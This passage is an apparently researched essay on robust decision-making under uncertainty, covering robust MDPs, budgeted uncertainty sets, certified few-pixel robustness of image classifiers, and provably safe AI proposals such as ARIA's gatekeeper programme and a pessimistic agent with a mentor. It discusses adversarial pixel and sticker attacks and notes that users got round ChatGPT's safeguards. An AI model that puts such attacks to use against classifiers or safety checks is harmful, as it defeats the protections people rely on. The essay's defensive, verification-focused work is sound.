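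One proposal is to plot expected cost against *worst-case sensitivity*, the rate at which the worst average cost rises as the set begins to grow from size zero. For one common family of sets, this rate is proportional to the standard deviation of the cost. When the cost varies widely, some outcomes are extreme, and a small error in their probabilities changes the average a lot.

Their example is a shop that buys an item for 2, sells it for 10 and loses another 4 for each unit of demand it can't meet. Demand usually comes from a distribution that averages 10, but one time in ten it comes from one that averages 100. Based on 100 simulated demands, the nominal solution is to order 24 items, with an expected profit of 13.2 and a sensitivity of 211. A small set lowers the sensitivity to 190 and the profit to 10.3. With a much larger set, the shop orders 44 items, and the profit falls to 3.3 while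 the sensitivity falls only to 186.

The shop would give up 22% of its expected profit for the first 10% reduction in sensitivity, and another 53% for a further 2%. Few owners would accept the second trade, and they couldn't have seen how bad it was from a confidence level of 95%. The curve can also show that the shop should change the problem instead. With an option to return unsold items for 0.75 each, ordering 44 has a sensitivity of 178 and the same expected profit, provided the supplier charges no more than the option is worth on average.

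This partly answers the complaint. Gotoh and colleagues say that there is no correct size, and the owner still has to decide how much profit to give up. But the owner can now see what each size costs and how much sensitivity it removes.

But the curve depends on the type of set, and different types can lead to opposite changes. A set that only caps how much the probability of each outcome can rise leads the shop to order 18 items, fewer than the nominal 24. With a Wasserstein set, the sensitivity is the same for every order between the lowest and highest recorded demand, so the curve doesn't help choose an order in that range.

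Worst-case sensitivity is also a poor guide to large errors, because it measures only the initial rate. The sets that produced orders of 18 and 44 only change the probabilities of demands already in the data, so a demand higher than any on record has zero probability in every distribution they contain, however large the radius.

### Searching outward from a poor estimate

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim's *info-gap decision theory* also starts from an estimate and a performance requirement. A decision's robustness is the largest distance h such that the decision meets the requirement for every value within h of the estimate. The planner picks the decision with the largest h. Ben-Haim proposed the theory for severe uncertainty, and people have applied it to problems from vibrating beams to endangered parrots.

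The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich objects that under severe uncertainty the estimate may be badly wrong. In *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010), he writes that info-gap can only find decisions that are robust "in the neighborhood of a poor estimate". He also calls it a simple case of two much older ideas, the radius of stability and Abraham Wald's worst-case rule.

Suppose a quantity could be anything from 0 to 1,000, and the estimate is 10. One decision works for values from 6 to 14, and another for values from 7 to 1,000. Info-gap theory ranks the first higher because it tolerates an error of 4 in either direction, while the second tolerates only 3. But the first decision works for less than 1% of the possible range, and the second for more than 99%.

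Ben-Haim replies that his method seeks an acceptable outcome rather than the best possible worst case. If the uncertainty has no known limit, the worst outcome may be unboundedly bad whatever one decides. It is also reasonable to start from the best available estimate and ask how wrong it can be before a plan fails.

The reply is a good defence of calculating h, but not of ranking decisions by h alone. A larger h is reassuring if values near the estimate are more likely than distant ones, which is a claim about probability. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, similarly ask whether robust satisficing seems plausible as a rule for long-term policy only because people implicitly assume probabilities that deep uncertainty is supposed to rule out.

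The globalized counterpart and robust satisficing are less exposed to Sniedovich's objection, because their conditions extend to every physically possible value or every distribution. In the example, both would account for the first decision's failure at 500. But both still measure distance from a chosen range or estimate. If that choice is far off, the limit on the damage is still valid but may be too loose to be useful.

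### When a small excess causes total failure

Limiting how fast a violation grows is most useful when the harm grows gradually too. A cable's heating rises with the square of the current. If the building's cable is rated for 1,000 kW, then on the coldest possible day Plan B heats it about 6% more than its rated load would, which may only shorten its life a little. Plan A heats it about 42% more, which could damage it within hours.

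Crashes can also vary in severity. If the rear car in the earlier braking example had been half a metre short of the distance it needed, it would have hit the stationary car at only 2 m/s.

Now suppose a circuit breaker cuts off the whole building as soon as the load exceeds 1,000 kW. An excess of 1 kW then does as much harm as an excess of 190 kW, so it makes no difference how slowly the load rises past the limit. Plan B is still better, because it trips the breaker only when the temperature is more than 5 degrees below the normal range, compared with 1 degree for Plan A.

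The manager could apply the globalized condition to the harm itself. Suppose an outage costs £100,000 and the manager accepts at most £20,000 of harm per degree outside the normal range. No outage is then acceptable until the temperature is 5 degrees outside that range. This is the same as requiring the constraint to hold fully over a range 5 degrees wider, so for sudden failures the method only gives a larger uncertainty set, with the usual price of robustness.

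Engineers can sometimes make a sudden failure more gradual, as load shedding did in the 2019 outage. The manager could install a controller that switches off a few heaters whenever the load gets close to 1,000 kW. It would have to act before the breaker trips, and keep working in weather that nobody planned for.

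## Budgets for a model of the world that is uncertain at every step

A controller that switches off heaters or steers a drone acts many times, and each action changes the situation it faces next. Researchers usually model both such controllers and AI agents as *Markov decision processes* (MDPs). An MDP has a list of states, a list of actions, a reward for each step, and a table of transition probabilities, which give the chance of reaching each next state from the current state and action. These chances don't depend on how the system reached its current state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward.

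The transition probabilities usually come from limited data, and errors in them can lead to a bad policy. A robust MDP therefore puts these probabilities in an uncertainty set, and the goal is to find the policy with the best worst case over that set. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) and *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) showed how to do this efficiently for sets of a certain shape. That shape also makes the policies overcautious, and much of the later research tries to relax it.

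### A headwind in both directions

The literature describes the worst case as the choices of an imaginary opponent called nature. An uncertainty set is *rectangular* if nature's choice of probabilities in one state never limits its choice in another.

Suppose a drone delivers a parcel to a village and flies back in a steady wind of unknown direction. Each leg has a 1% chance of failure in a tailwind and a 5% chance in a headwind. A steady wind can oppose only one of the two legs, so the trip fails with probability 6.0%. A rectangular uncertainty set also allows a headwind on both legs, which raises the worst-case probability of failure to 9.8%.

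Rectangular sets are popular because they allow dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of the task. It finds the value of every state with one step to go, uses those values to find the best action with two steps to go, and so on. In the robust version, the value of state s is

V(s) = max over actions a of { min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) [r(s, a, s′) + V′(s′)] }

Here P(s, a) is the set of allowed probabilities for that state and action, r is the reward and V′(s′) is the value of the next state. The inner minimum is a small problem that the planner can solve separately for each state and action. In a shorter account of their work, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui report "practically no extra computing cost" compared with ordinary dynamic programming.

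With a steady wind, the worst case for the return leg depends on the wind on the way out, so the return leg has no single worst-case value. This dependence can make the problem very hard for general uncertainty sets. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes (Grand-Clément, 2026), shows that even finding the worst case of one given policy can be NP-hard. In the proof, the worst case reaches a certain level only if a network contains a route that visits every point once and returns to its start, and finding such a route is NP-hard.

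The efficient method also plans for a worst case in which the probabilities can change at every step, even if the true ones never change. Nilim and El Ghaoui solve this version because the one with fixed probabilities seems hard. The difference matters if the agent can learn. Suppose, as in an example of Grand-Clément's, that one of two actions always gives a good result and the other a bad one, and the agent doesn't know which is which. If the good action stays the same, the agent can try one at random and choose correctly from then on, which averages 9.5 good results in ten tries. If the two actions can swap at every step, the agent can't guarantee an average above 5.

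### Ten steps with a budget

Suppose an agent must complete ten steps in a row, and a failure at any step ruins the task. The nominal chance of failure is 1% per step, but it could be as high as 5% at any step.

| Steps at their worst | Chance that the task fails |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6% |
| 1 | 13.2% |
| 2 | 16.7% |
| 3 | 20.1% |
| 10 | 40.1% |

A rectangular set requires the agent to plan for the last row. If at most two steps can be at their worst, the risk is 16.7%, well under half the risk in that row.

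*Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) proposes a budget of this kind for MDPs. Every state has nominal probabilities and rewards, along with a set of values they might take instead, and at most D deviations from the nominal values can occur. The two versions differ in what nature and the agent know.

In the first version, nature fixes the deviations in advance, in at most D states, and the agent never sees them. This problem is NP-hard even if each state's possible values lie on a line segment. But it can be solved in polynomial time if only the rewards are uncertain, because the policy alone then determines how often the agent visits each state. The worst case has deviations in the D states where they reduce the agent's reward the most, much as the worst case under a budget of Γ falls on the heaters with the largest errors.

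*Trading Safety Versus Performance* (Chow, Pavone and colleagues, 2015) applies a similar budget to sending a swarm of robots to a set of targets before a deadline. Faster robots fail more often, so the plan maximizes the chance of success while keeping the expected duration within the deadline. The budget Γ caps the total error in the model's travel times but doesn't apply to the transition probabilities, so the problem remains a linear program. A transformation keeps the number of constraints small.

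### An agent that counts deviations

In the second version, nature chooses as the task unfolds, and the budget limits how many time steps can have a deviation. After each step, the agent learns whether a deviation occurred.

The second version gives nature more power. Suppose a robot is equally likely to reach either of two bridges. Each bridge has an estimated 1% chance of failing, but the true chance could be 5%, and the budget allows one such deviation. In the first version, nature has to pick a bridge in advance, so the worst-case risk is 3%. In the second, it can pick after the robot reaches a bridge, so the worst-case risk is 5%.

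Despite this, the second version is much easier to solve. Mannor and colleagues enlarge the state to a pair (s, d), where d is the number of deviations left. The value of each pair is

V(s, d) = max over actions of min { value under the nominal model with d left, worst value under a deviation with d − 1 left }

When d is zero, only the nominal term remains. The enlarged problem has D + 1 copies of the original states and is rectangular, so dynamic programming works again. The computing time grows roughly in proportion to D.

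The best action can depend on d. Suppose the agent in the ten-step task can also do any step carefully, with a failure chance of exactly 2%. With three steps to go and one deviation left, three careful steps fail with probability 5.9% and three ordinary ones with probability up to 6.9%, so the agent should be careful. Once no deviations are left, three ordinary steps fail with probability only 3.0%, so the agent should switch to those. With a rectangular set, it would be careful at every step. As with the drone in gusts, an agent that replans with a fresh budget each time loses the benefit of counting past deviations.

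Mannor and colleagues also give a formula for choosing D when deviations are independent. If each of the ten steps has a 5% chance of deviating, the formula gives a budget of four at 99% confidence, while an exact calculation gives three. For 100 steps the formula gives 13, and for 1,000 steps it gives 73. The budget is a smaller share of the steps in a longer task, but that share can't fall below the 5% that deviate on average.

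The formula fails if the deviations have a common cause, as with the heaters. With independent deviations, more than two of the ten steps deviate in about 1.2% of runs. If one cause puts all ten steps at their worst in 5% of runs, those runs exceed the budget of two and have a risk of 40.1%. A modelling mistake can also make every step deviate, for example if someone estimated the failure chance badly and it is really 5% at every step.

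### Can the agent see a deviation?

An agent can't count deviations unless it can recognize them. Grand-Clément calls this requirement a significant departure from ordinary robust MDPs, where the agent sees only which state comes next. In the ten-step task, a successful step looks the same whether its failure chance was 1% or 5%. The agent can still do every step in the ordinary way and keep the 16.7% guarantee, because that plan doesn't use the count. But without the count, it can't tell when to switch between careful and ordinary steps.

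Mannor and colleagues describe two situations in which an agent can tell that a deviation has occurred. There may be an outside signal, such as a storm on a helicopter's route, or the deviation may produce results that almost never happen otherwise. Their experiment uses the second situation, in a simulated shop that has room for 20 items, which it buys for 5 each and sells for 50. The shop pays 2n² a day to hold n items and a penalty of 7n² for turning away n customers. About ten customers come on an ordinary day, but on rare days 20 come.

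The simulation covered 100,000 runs of 100 days at three rush rates. With a budget near the expected number of rushes, the shop did about as well as one that knew the true rate. It did worse with budgets of 0 and 100. A budget of 100 means preparing for a rush every day, which is expensive because holding 20 items costs 800 a day, while holding ten costs 200.

This is rather weak evidence for the method. The rushes were independent, as the formula for D assumes, and a planner who knows the expected number of rushes could include them in an ordinary MDP. The budget should help most when nobody knows the rate, but then it's also hard to pick a good budget.

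The shop can also mistake an ordinary day for a deviation. Twenty or more customers come on about one ordinary day in 290, so over 100 days there is a 29% chance of at least one false alarm. Mannor and colleagues suggest allowing for one or two extra deviations, which seems enough here. For systems that always deviate slightly, they also propose a version in which a small deviation uses up only part of a unit of the budget.

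### How much coupling is tractable

The later paper *Robust MDPs with k-rectangular uncertainty* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2016) extends the idea to a larger family of sets. It considers which choices nature still has in the remaining states once its choices in some states are known. With a rectangular set, these remaining choices are always the same. With a budget of D deviations, they depend only on how many deviations are left, so there are at most D + 1 possible sets of remaining choices. An uncertainty set is *k-rectangular* if there are never more than k. The planner adds a label to the state to record which one applies, and the problem grows by a factor of at most k.

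The generalization is elegant, but k can be very large. Suppose a planner has 20 candidate models, each with its own rectangular set, and knows only that one of them is right. Each observation may rule out some candidates, and any combination might survive, so there can be over a million labels. Grand-Clément adds that the agent still has to observe nature's choices, and that it is unclear how to extend the method to tasks with no fixed end.

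Another approach assumes that a few hidden factors drive the probabilities in all states. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes: Beyond Rectangularity*, Goyal and Grand-Clément show that the robust policy is easy to compute if the factors vary independently, and they call their model significantly less conservative than earlier ones. But according to Grand-Clément's 2026 notes, if rewards don't depend on the next state, a policy has the same worst case over the model's uncertainty set as over the smallest rectangular set that contains it. Linking the states then achieves nothing by itself, so the improvement must come from allowing a narrower range of probabilities in each state.

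Recent papers confirm that general coupling is difficult. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) points out that coupled sets arise naturally when transitions share parameters, as the drone's two legs share a wind, but equations like the one above typically fail for such sets. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes*, find an exception for sets that cap the overall size of the error across all states. For these sets, which resemble an ellipsoid or a Γ budget applied to the whole table of probabilities, they can compute the worst case of a given policy far more efficiently than by brute force. This is promising, but finding the best policy takes more than evaluating a given one.

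### A set that probably doesn't contain the truth

The other way to be less cautious is to shrink the set within each state. The usual method, which Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2010) follow in another paper called *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, is to build a region that contains the true probabilities with, say, 95% confidence. These regions can be very large. With 20 states, two actions and 100 observations of every state-action pair, a standard formula gives a region that still allows 32 percentage points of probability to move from the best next state to the worst.

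Petrik and Russell argue in *Beyond Confidence Regions* (2019) that the set doesn't have to contain the true model. Suppose an action leads to state A or B, each worth 10, or to state C, worth nothing. Only the probability of C matters, but a confidence region also has to cover every plausible split between A and B. If the planner is 95% sure that C has a probability of at most 30%, the set needs only one model, such as 35% for A, 35% for B and 30% for C. The action is worth 7 under that model, and its true value is at least 7 with 95% probability. The true model almost certainly differs from this one, just as real outcomes can lie outside an ellipsoidal set whose guarantee holds.

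In a full MDP the values aren't known in advance, because they depend on the set, which in turn depends on the values. Petrik and Russell's algorithm, RSVF, deals with this by repetition:

1. Start from a prior distribution over models, update it with the data and draw sample models from the result.
2. Take a guess at the value of every state. For each state and action, use the samples to find a level that the true expected value exceeds with high probability.
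3. Build a small set that includes at least one model at or below this level, then solve the robust MDP with it.
4. Check whether the set is also safe for the new state values. If not, add them to the list of guesses and build a set that is safe for the whole list.

The loop may never finish, in which case the planner can fall back on an ordinary region where necessary.

Petrik and Russell first tested a single action with five possible next states, worth 1 to 5. If 100 observations are spread evenly over the five states, the estimated value is 3. By a rough calculation, the standard region then guarantees only about 2.28, while RSVF with a uniform prior guarantees about 2.77, so RSVF's safety margin is about a third as large. In the experiment, RSVF's guarantees failed about 5% of the time, as intended, while those from confidence regions never failed.

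RSVF also gave tighter guarantees on two full MDPs: a standard test problem called RiverSwim and a model of controlling an animal population. But none of the robust methods' guarantees failed there, so even RSVF was too cautious. One likely reason is that it divides the allowed risk among all the state-action pairs. With 20 states and two actions, a total risk of 5% leaves 0.125% for each pair. Petrik and Russell drew 1,000 samples per pair, and only about one of them would be that rare, so the level is also a noisy estimate.

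The tighter guarantee depends on the prior. A standard confidence region contains the true model, whatever it is, with a stated probability over the data the planner might have collected. RSVF's 95% is a degree of belief about the true model, given the data and the prior. In the single-action test, Petrik and Russell drew the true models from the same prior that the algorithm used, so the 5% failure rate doesn't show how RSVF performs when the prior is wrong.

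Suppose the agent's true chance of failure is 1% per step, which makes the risk 9.6% for the ten-step task. It then has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a failure. If it does, a planner with a uniform prior can be 95% sure that the chance of failure is below 2.9% per step, or 26% for the whole task. A planner who starts out confident, with a prior equivalent to 1,000 earlier successes, gets limits of 0.27% per step and 2.7% for the task from the same data, both below the true values.

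An RSVF set is also less reusable than a confidence region, which covers every policy at once. If someone later changes the rewards or picks a different policy, the planner has to build a new set.

### States that the model leaves out

All of these sets contain different probabilities for moving between the same listed states. In their tests, Petrik and Russell made the standard regions smaller by treating any transition missing from the data as impossible. A planner can instead allow every listed transition, but changing the probabilities cannot add an unlisted state.

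The sets also leave out causes of failure that the states don't record. Suppose the agent deletes a file at step three that it will need at step nine. Step three counts as a success, but step nine is then certain to fail, even though the set allows at most a 5% chance of failure. The planner could fix this by adding the file to the state, but only if it anticipated the problem.

A planner could add a state called "anything else", give it the worst possible value and allow a small chance of reaching it at every step. At 0.1% per step, the chance of reaching it within 1,000 steps is 63%, so the guarantee would probably be vacuous for long tasks. A much smaller chance would keep the guarantee useful, but the planner would have to justify it without records of the events that the state covers.

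## Verifying a neural network against a few changed pixels

The chance of reaching an unlisted state is an estimate, and it could be badly wrong. One branch of AI verification needs no such estimate, because its budget is part of the claim being verified. The claim is that an image classifier gives the same answer no matter which pixels of a picture somebody changes, up to a small fixed number.

An image classifier is a neural network that turns pixel values into a score for each class, such as the digits 0 to 9, and picks the class with the highest score. A *neural network verifier* is a program that tries to prove that a trained network picks the same class for an image and every altered version in a given set. It calculates a lower bound on the gap between the original class's score and each other class's score across the whole set. If every bound is above zero, the class is the same for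 every image in the set. Fast verifiers calculate these bounds by replacing each neuron's response with straight lines above and below it. The resulting bounds are valid but loose, so these verifiers sometimes fail to prove a true claim. *Complete* verifiers always reach the right answer eventually, but *Robustness Verification against Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (2026) describes them as generally requiring too much computation to be practical.

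### The budget inside the claim

If every pixel can take any value, the set contains every possible image, and the claim that all images in the set get the same answer is false for any classifier that ever gives two different answers. A *few-pixel* set is much smaller. It contains only images that differ from the original in at most t pixels, each of which can take any value from black to white.

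This is nearly Bertsimas and Sim's budget with Γ = t. Their set also allows partial deviations, so a budget of three would let six pixels go halfway. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks*, show that the difference doesn't matter for a verifier that works with straight lines (ℓ₀ is shorthand for counting the changed pixels). They write δᵢ for the change in pixel i as a fraction of the largest change possible in that direction. The smallest convex set that contains all the few-pixel changes consists of the images for which

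δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ ≤ t, with every δᵢ between 0 and 1

A linear function has the same worst case over this set as over the few-pixel changes. As in the heater problem, that worst case is the sum of the t largest terms.

In their example, a neuron computes 2y₁ − 3y₂ + 7y₃ from three inputs between −1 and 1. For the original inputs the total is 3.95, and changing the inputs can lower it by at most 1.4, 3 and 11.55 respectively. If all three can change, the total can fall to −12. If only two can change, it can fall only to −10.6. This small improvement raises the lower bound on the whole network's output from −1 to 0.05, which proves that the output is never negative. For a real image, the bound adds up three or four terms instead of hundreds, so the improvement is much larger.

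This bound still isn't large enough, because its looseness builds up from layer to layer. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tried it on eight networks with a budget of one pixel. It proved robustness in only 230 of the 692 cases that an exact method had shown to be robust, and in none for the networks that classify clothing or colour photographs.

### Covering billions of choices with larger groups

A verifier could instead check one set of pixels at a time, letting those pixels take any value and holding the rest fixed. The bounds are then much tighter, but there are too many sets to check. A 28-by-28 image has 784 pixels, which gives about 80 million ways to choose three, 15.6 billion ways to choose four and 2.4 trillion ways to choose five. At 1,000 checks a second, three pixels would take 22 hours, four would take six months and five would take 77 years.

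Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen (2023), in *Deep Learning Robustness Verification for Few-Pixel Attacks*, found a way to check far fewer cases. If no change to a group of 30 pixels can alter the class, then no change to any three pixels within that group can alter it either. One proof for the group therefore replaces 4,060 proofs for sets of three. Their verifier, Calzone, works as follows:

1. Try random groups of different sizes, and record how often a fast verifier can prove them safe and how long it takes. Use these results to choose the group size.
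2. Build a *covering design*, which is a list of groups of that size such that every set of t pixels lies inside at least one group.
3. Ask the fast verifier about each group, letting all of its pixels take any value while the rest of the image stays fixed.
4. If a proof fails, cover that group with smaller groups and check those.
5. If a group has shrunk to t pixels and the proof still fails, pass it to an exact solver, which either proves it safe or finds an altered image that changes the class.

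In a small case of step 2, with four pixels and t = 2, each of the six pairs of pixels lies in at least one of the three groups {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and {2, 3, 4}.

The method is sound because the changed pixels in any allowed image all lie in some group, and the proof for that group covers the image. Splitting a group preserves this, since the smaller groups cover every set of t pixels in the larger one. A failed proof for a large group doesn't show that the claim is false, because changing 30 pixels may alter the class even if changing three can't. Given unlimited time, the method is also complete, because the splitting stops at groups of t pixels, which the exact solver settles. In practice the user sets a time limit, and some images remain undecided.

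### Results from 2023 to 2026

Calzone handled changes of up to five pixels, typically in a few minutes per image and in a few hours for the hardest cases. Using an exact solver for everything was already impractical at three pixels.

*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) introduced a successor called CoVerD, which allows groups of different sizes. Before building a covering, CoVerD predicts how long several possible ones would take. It was up to 5.1 times as fast as Calzone on average, and it proved some claims about six pixels within 42 minutes.

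Both tools let every pixel in a group change, although the claim being verified allows only t changes. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen therefore applied the limit of t changes inside each group too. The fast verifier could then prove larger groups safe, so it needed fewer of them. This made verification 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on CoVerD's hardest benchmarks.

*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) has the strongest results so far. The earlier tools need groups that contain all the changed pixels, but FocusBranch can also work with a group that contains only some of them. With a budget of five, for example, it can check a case in which pixel 300 may change along with any four others. Only 784 such cases, one for each pixel, cover the whole claim. If one fails, FocusBranch splits it by fixing a second pixel, then a third. It samples a few cases beforehand to decide whether to start this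 way or with a covering design.

Deng and colleagues tested 13 networks on handwritten digits (the MNIST collection), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). They left out images that the network misclassified and images with an already known attack within the budget. The time limit was 30 minutes per image, or an hour for the largest network. The table totals their results and compares them with those of the improved 2025 version of CoVerD.

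| Pixels that may change | Images to prove | Proved by FocusBranch | Proved by improved CoVerD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 954 | 952 | 950 |
| 4 | 849 | 839 | 782 |
| 5 | 740 | 641 | 375 |
| 6 | 646 | 367 | 131 |

With five changed pixels, the proofs took an average of 75 seconds for networks whose layers are fully connected and 151 seconds for convolutional networks, the usual design for images. The comparison slightly favors FocusBranch. CoVerD's earlier tests allowed five hours per image, and some of FocusBranch's speed comes from processing many cases at once on graphics cards, which the improved CoVerD can't do.

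Eleven of the networks were tested on five-pixel changes, with 100 images each. Of these 1,100 images, the networks misclassified 42. Another 318, nearly three in ten, had a known attack that changes five pixels or fewer, so no verifier could certify them. FocusBranch proved 641 of the remaining 740 robust and left 99 undecided. It therefore proved 58% of all the images, or 87% once the misclassified and attackable ones are left out.

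The networks are also small. The largest has about 35,000 neurons, and Deng and colleagues tested it on only ten images, with three changed pixels. The same mathematics applies to text, where an attacker might replace up to t words, but the researchers leave language models to future work.

### What lies outside the set

Suppose a network has a certificate for three pixels on a particular image. Changing three pixels to any values, such as from black to white, would not change the class. But if a cloud moves and the whole picture becomes 1% brighter, nearly every pixel changes and the new image lies outside the set. The network may well classify that image correctly, but the certificate doesn't cover it, even though a person would probably notice the three white dots more easily than the change in brightness.

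Other verifiers cover changes like this. The most common kind lets every pixel change slightly, say by up to 2% of its range, which includes the brighter picture but excludes any picture in which a pixel goes from black to white. *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (2022) describes a tool for sets defined by image features instead of pixel counts. A user can obtain several certificates for the same image, but they don't necessarily cover combinations of changes. A picture that is 1% brighter and has three white dots lies outside both the few-pixel set and the set of slight changes.

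The certificate also covers only one image, so each new picture from a camera needs its own proof. An attacker may have altered the picture before it reaches the network. If the attacker changed at most three pixels, the original is within three pixels of the altered picture, so a certificate for the altered picture shows that the network would have put the original in the same class. That class may still be wrong for both pictures. Proofs that take a minute or more are also far too slow for a moving car.

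### Which attackers keep to the budget

The manager's budget of 25 bad heaters was an assumption that could turn out wrong on a single cold day, but a correct proof that changing three pixels never alters the class of a given image can't be disproved by later events. Lowering t from five to three makes the proof easier to find, and the proof is still sound. However, it covers fewer attacks, so the only risk is that a real attacker can do something outside the range it covers.

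In security research, a *threat model* describes what an attacker can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats it as "an integral component of the defense itself", because nobody can test a defence without knowing the conditions under which it should work. The few-pixel budget is a very precise threat model, but few attackers have to stay within it.

Someone who can edit an image file can change 50 pixels as easily as three. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), a standard network for classifying photographs was about 17% accurate when attacks could change 20 pixels, and about 3% accurate when they could change 50. At the network's usual image size of 224 by 224, 50 pixels are 0.1% of the picture. The risk that a person will notice is the main thing that might limit such an attacker to a few pixels, but often nobody looks at the image.

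An attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign does face a physical limit, because the sticker can change many pixels but only ones next to one another. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels exceeds any budget in the table, yet it fits into a 28 by 28 image in only 576 positions, so a verifier could check each position separately. A set made of patches is therefore more realistic for this attacker and much easier to count. The patches still need a maximum size, and a sticker covers about four times as many pixels when the car halves its distance to the sign.

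The few-pixel budget fits best when separate devices supply the inputs. For example, a classifier might read 784 separately wired sensors in a warehouse where an intruder has time to tamper with only three. A proof for t = 3 covers anything those three sensors might report. But three is an estimate here, like the number of power stations that may fail together. A stolen password that controls every sensor would be a common cause that could alter more than three at once, which the proof doesn't cover.

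Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that users may expect more from "guaranteed" robustness than the certificates provide, which can itself create security risks. *Is Certifying ℓₚ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends certificates for simple sets of changes as a minimal requirement for using a model where security matters. These views are compatible. If changing three pixels makes a network misclassify a 4 as a 9, that fault is worth fixing even if no attacker would work that way, but a network without it may still have many others.

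A larger budget isn't always a better requirement either. With enough pixels, an attacker could close the gaps in a handwritten 3 and turn it into an 8, and a good classifier should then change its answer. The budgets of three to six pixels in these tests work well for comparing verifiers, but they don't come from a study of what attackers can do. A user defending against a real threat may need a set that no current verifier can handle, and a certificate for three pixels would be a poor substitute.

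## Proposals for provably safe AI that tune a set of world models

A certificate for three pixels covers a classifier's answer, but not the effects of acting on it. To prove that an AI system won't injure a patient or black out a city, someone has to model the hospital or the power grid too. Any single model may be wrong, so several researchers have proposed guarantees that hold for a whole set of models. Two of these proposals include a number that controls the size of the set, much as Γ does for the heaters.

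### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. The *world model* describes the AI system's surroundings. The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, for example by requiring the chance of a collision to stay below one in a million. The *verifier* is a program that checks the system against the specification within the world model, and produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. The paper argues that testing alone can't justify enough confidence in powerful systems. For example, ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release.

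The world model can represent uncertainty as *Bayesian*, with a probability for each possibility, or as *Knightian*, with a set of possible behaviours and no probabilities. The Knightian approach is for cases where nobody can justify a probability, and it requires the verifier to check the specification for every behaviour in the set. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest it for human behaviour, because a model of people that is both accurate and understandable may be impossible.

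Suppose a warehouse robot shares an aisle with a worker. There is a 20% chance that the floor is wet, and the worker may walk anywhere at up to 2 m/s. If the worker moves in the worst possible way, the robot has a 0.1% chance of hitting them on a dry floor and a 1% chance on a wet one. The verifier can then certify a risk of at most 0.28%. If the chance of a wet floor is known only to be between 10% and 30%, the bound rises to 0.37%. Mathematicians call such a range an *imprecise probability*, which amounts to a set of distributions, like the one that kept the simulated drone so far from the wall.

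Dalrymple and colleagues also note that if a world model has at most an ε chance of error at each step, a policy that is safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, this bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but 37% if ε is one in a thousand. The verifier can't supply ε, because ε is a claim about how well the model covers reality.

### ARIA's change of plan

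The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work on these ideas, with a budget of £59 million, according to its *Safeguarded AI*. Its original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

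In November 2025 the agency cancelled a competition for a team to develop specialized AI for this work. Dalrymple, who then ran the programme, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving so fast that he expected them to gain most of the necessary abilities anyway. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme has moved £18 million into software tools for modelling and proof, and its first applications are in cybersecurity.

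The plan still includes uncertainty about the world model. Ammann wants a modelling language that can express both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, and verification that extends to models with imprecise probabilities. She also wants monitors that check, while a system is running, whether observations fit its model. But she gives no rule for how wide the probability ranges should be. As AI produces more of the proofs, she expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit.

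Starting with cybersecurity makes coverage easier. A proof that a firewall blocks every forbidden message can cover all possible messages, and it requires modeling little besides the hardware the firewall runs on. A proof that an AI's medical advice won't harm anyone would require a model of the patients.

### A pessimistic agent and its mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealized agent that plans for the worst of several world models. The agent starts with a list of models, possibly infinite, and gives each one a prior weight. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule after every observation. At each step it ranks the models by weight and takes them from the top until their total weight exceeds β. It then chooses the policy π that maximizes

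min over models ν in the set of V(π, ν)

where V(π, ν) is the expected reward of policy π if model ν is true. A designer makes the agent more pessimistic by raising β towards 1.

Unlike the models in a robust MDP, these world models can depend on the whole history, so the designer doesn't have to list the states. Cohen and Hutter point out that the earlier robust methods assume the transition probabilities are roughly known everywhere. To learn those probabilities, an agent would have to visit every failure state it is supposed to avoid.

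A pessimistic agent has little reason to try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, which can be a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step the agent randomly draws one world model and one model of the mentor, with probability proportional to their weights, and uses them to calculate how much reward the mentor would earn. The mentor chooses the next action if this reward exceeds the agent's best worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if the agent's best worst-case reward is zero.

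Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent expects at least as much reward as the mentor would get, and that the probability of consulting the mentor falls to zero. Their main safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

(1 − β) / w(E)

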